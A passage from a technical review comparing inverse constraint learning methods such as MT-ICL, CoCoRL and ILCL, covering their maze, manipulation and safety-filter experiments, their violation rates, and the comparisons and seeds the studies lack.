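After one round, the learners already matched the experts' rewards and violations on all ten tasks. Further rounds brought the map close to the real maze. Kim and colleagues also tried to recover the walls without pooling the data. A network trained on one task produced false walls that would have blocked the way to more than half of the goals. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs, by averaging them or taking the highest value for each cell, did not produce a usable map either.

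Each of the ten networks was trained only on data from the parts of the maze that its own task's learner and expert visited, so its output elsewhere is extrapolation. This is probably why combining them failed. Taking the highest value keeps a false wall even if only one network predicts it, and averaging mixes outputs based on data with extrapolated ones. A network trained on pooled data learns from all the routes.

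These results support pooling, but they don't test MT-ICL on a new task, because all ten goals were in the training data. One could reasonably expect the recovered map to help the ant reach an eleventh goal, at least along corridors that the experts had used. But the experiment does not measure the excess cost on new tasks that Theorem 3.5 bounds. It also used only three seeds, and it relied on a planner with ready-made controllers, so it shows little about how well the method would work if reinforcement learning had to solve every task from scratch.

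### New environments and rules about order

Cho and colleagues tested MT-ICL in new environments as a baseline for ILCL, their method for learning temporal rules. In two navigation tasks, an agent had to avoid or visit coloured areas in a certain order. In the other two, a roller had to press on a surface only between two points, and a gripper had to keep a peg in contact with a hole while inserting it. A run counted as a violation if it broke the true rule at any time step.

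In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, though its rate still reached 32.5% on one navigation task. In new environments, MT-ICL and the other baselines broke the rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on the wiping task. Hier-AIRL, an inverse reinforcement learning method that divides behaviour into stages, broke the rules in fewer runs there, but often only because the roller got stuck at the start.

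MT-ICL's poor result was predictable because its cost function can't express rules about the order of events. The comparison therefore gives no evidence about how well MT-ICL transfers rules its cost function can express.

ILCL also broke the rule in 63.3% of runs when the peg task moved to steeper holes, although most of these violations were slight. Part of the problem lay in the policies, which did not always obey the formula that ILCL had learned. Cho and colleagues therefore also measured how often runs that did obey an example formula broke the true rule:

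| Task | Demonstrations | New environment | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | larger area, different regions | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in order | 20 | larger area, different regions | 18.5% |
| Press only between two points | 100 | wavy surfaces | 0% |
| Insert a peg while keeping contact | 100 | holes tilted by 45° or 90° | 11.2% |

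These rates are much lower, which suggests that the learned formulas were often nearly right and that enforcing them was harder. Cho and colleagues also used a formula learned in simulation to train a real robot arm, which inserted pegs into holes at three new angles. Each angle took about four hours of further training. No other experiment with ILCL, MT-ICL or CoCoRL used real hardware, and this one did not measure violation rates.

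### Collisions with a learned safety filter

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* tests whether a constraint learned with a variant of MT-ICL is accurate enough to train a safety filter. The table compares its filter with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a filter trained on the true safety labels. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, followed by the percentage that reached the goal:

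| Simulated system | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a round obstacle | 0, 9.8 | 0, 80.6 | 0, 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0, 95.0 | 0.2, 99.8 | 0.6, 99.4 |
| Car avoiding a square obstacle | 69.3, 6.4 | 1.8, 97.6 | 0.3, 99.6 |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 75.0, 0 | 17.1, 77.2 | 1.5, 98.0 |

The learned constraint worked almost as well as the true labels for the pendulum and the car. For the quadrotor, it led to about eleven times as many crashes as the true labels did. Much of this gap came from the shortcut that searches a grid of possible commands during training. Without the shortcut, training took about a quarter longer, but the crash rate fell to 9.3% and the success rate rose to 87.6%.

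The filter also depends on a cut-off for the learned constraint's value, above which a state is treated as unsafe. The best cut-off ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across systems, and a poor choice could make the filter much worse. The paper suggests choosing the cut-off on validation data. But measuring collisions in that data requires knowing what counts as a collision, which is often what the designer hoped to learn from the demonstrations.

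Each test used a single kind of task with varying starting points and, for the first robot, varying goals. The paper explains how to pool several tasks but does not test this. The results therefore support Kim and colleagues' constraint player but do not add to the evidence for sharing a constraint across tasks.

### The missing comparisons

No published study appears to compare CoCoRL directly with MT-ICL. Each paper chose other opponents:

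| Method | Compared with |
|---|---|
| CoCoRL | learned penalties, idealised imitation |
| MT-ICL | adapted method of Chou and colleagues, single-task and combined classifiers |
| ILCL | MT-ICL, two other constraint learners, two kinds of hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning |
| Barrier-function method | two earlier barrier-function methods, true labels |
| MOCI | two methods that assume one kind of demonstrator |
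| CF-KKT | ICSDICE and two imitation methods |

We can't rank the methods from these results because the papers use different environments and measure safety differently. A 1% violation rate could refer to runs in one paper and to time steps in another. The most recent paper, by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't provide a ranking either, because it compares CF-KKT only with methods that learn from fixed recordings.

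MOCI would be a natural method to compare with CoCoRL, since neither needs to know the demonstrators' preferences. Shah and colleagues report that, with two groups of travellers, MOCI found 95.5% of the forbidden cells on average, and 86.9% of the cells it banned were truly forbidden. CoCoRL avoids leaving forbidden cells open when its assumptions hold, but nobody has measured how much more return it would lose than MOCI on the same grids.

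The demonstrators also made the constraints easier to infer than they would be outside a simulator. Kim and colleagues trained their experts with the same constrained learning algorithm that their learner uses, and Lindner and colleagues optimised their demonstrators under the true constraints. Real drivers get distracted, misjudge distances and follow habits that no reward function in the simulator describes.

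Chou and colleagues used human data in their simulated bar experiment, but relied on known dynamics and a known formula for the reward. Qiao and colleagues also used human data in their motorway test, but looked for different rules for different types of driver. Neither experiment shows whether CoCoRL or MT-ICL could find one shared set of rules in recordings of people.

The small number of seeds matters most in the harder environments. If 100 independent runs are all safe, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such runs would be unsafe. With five safe runs, the same calculation only puts the rate below 45%, and with three, below 63%. The evidence for CoCoRL's safety in the driving simulation is stronger than five seeds alone could provide, because a theorem predicts it and the features match the true costs. MT-ICL's maze result has no such support, because the regression that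 trains the network does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.
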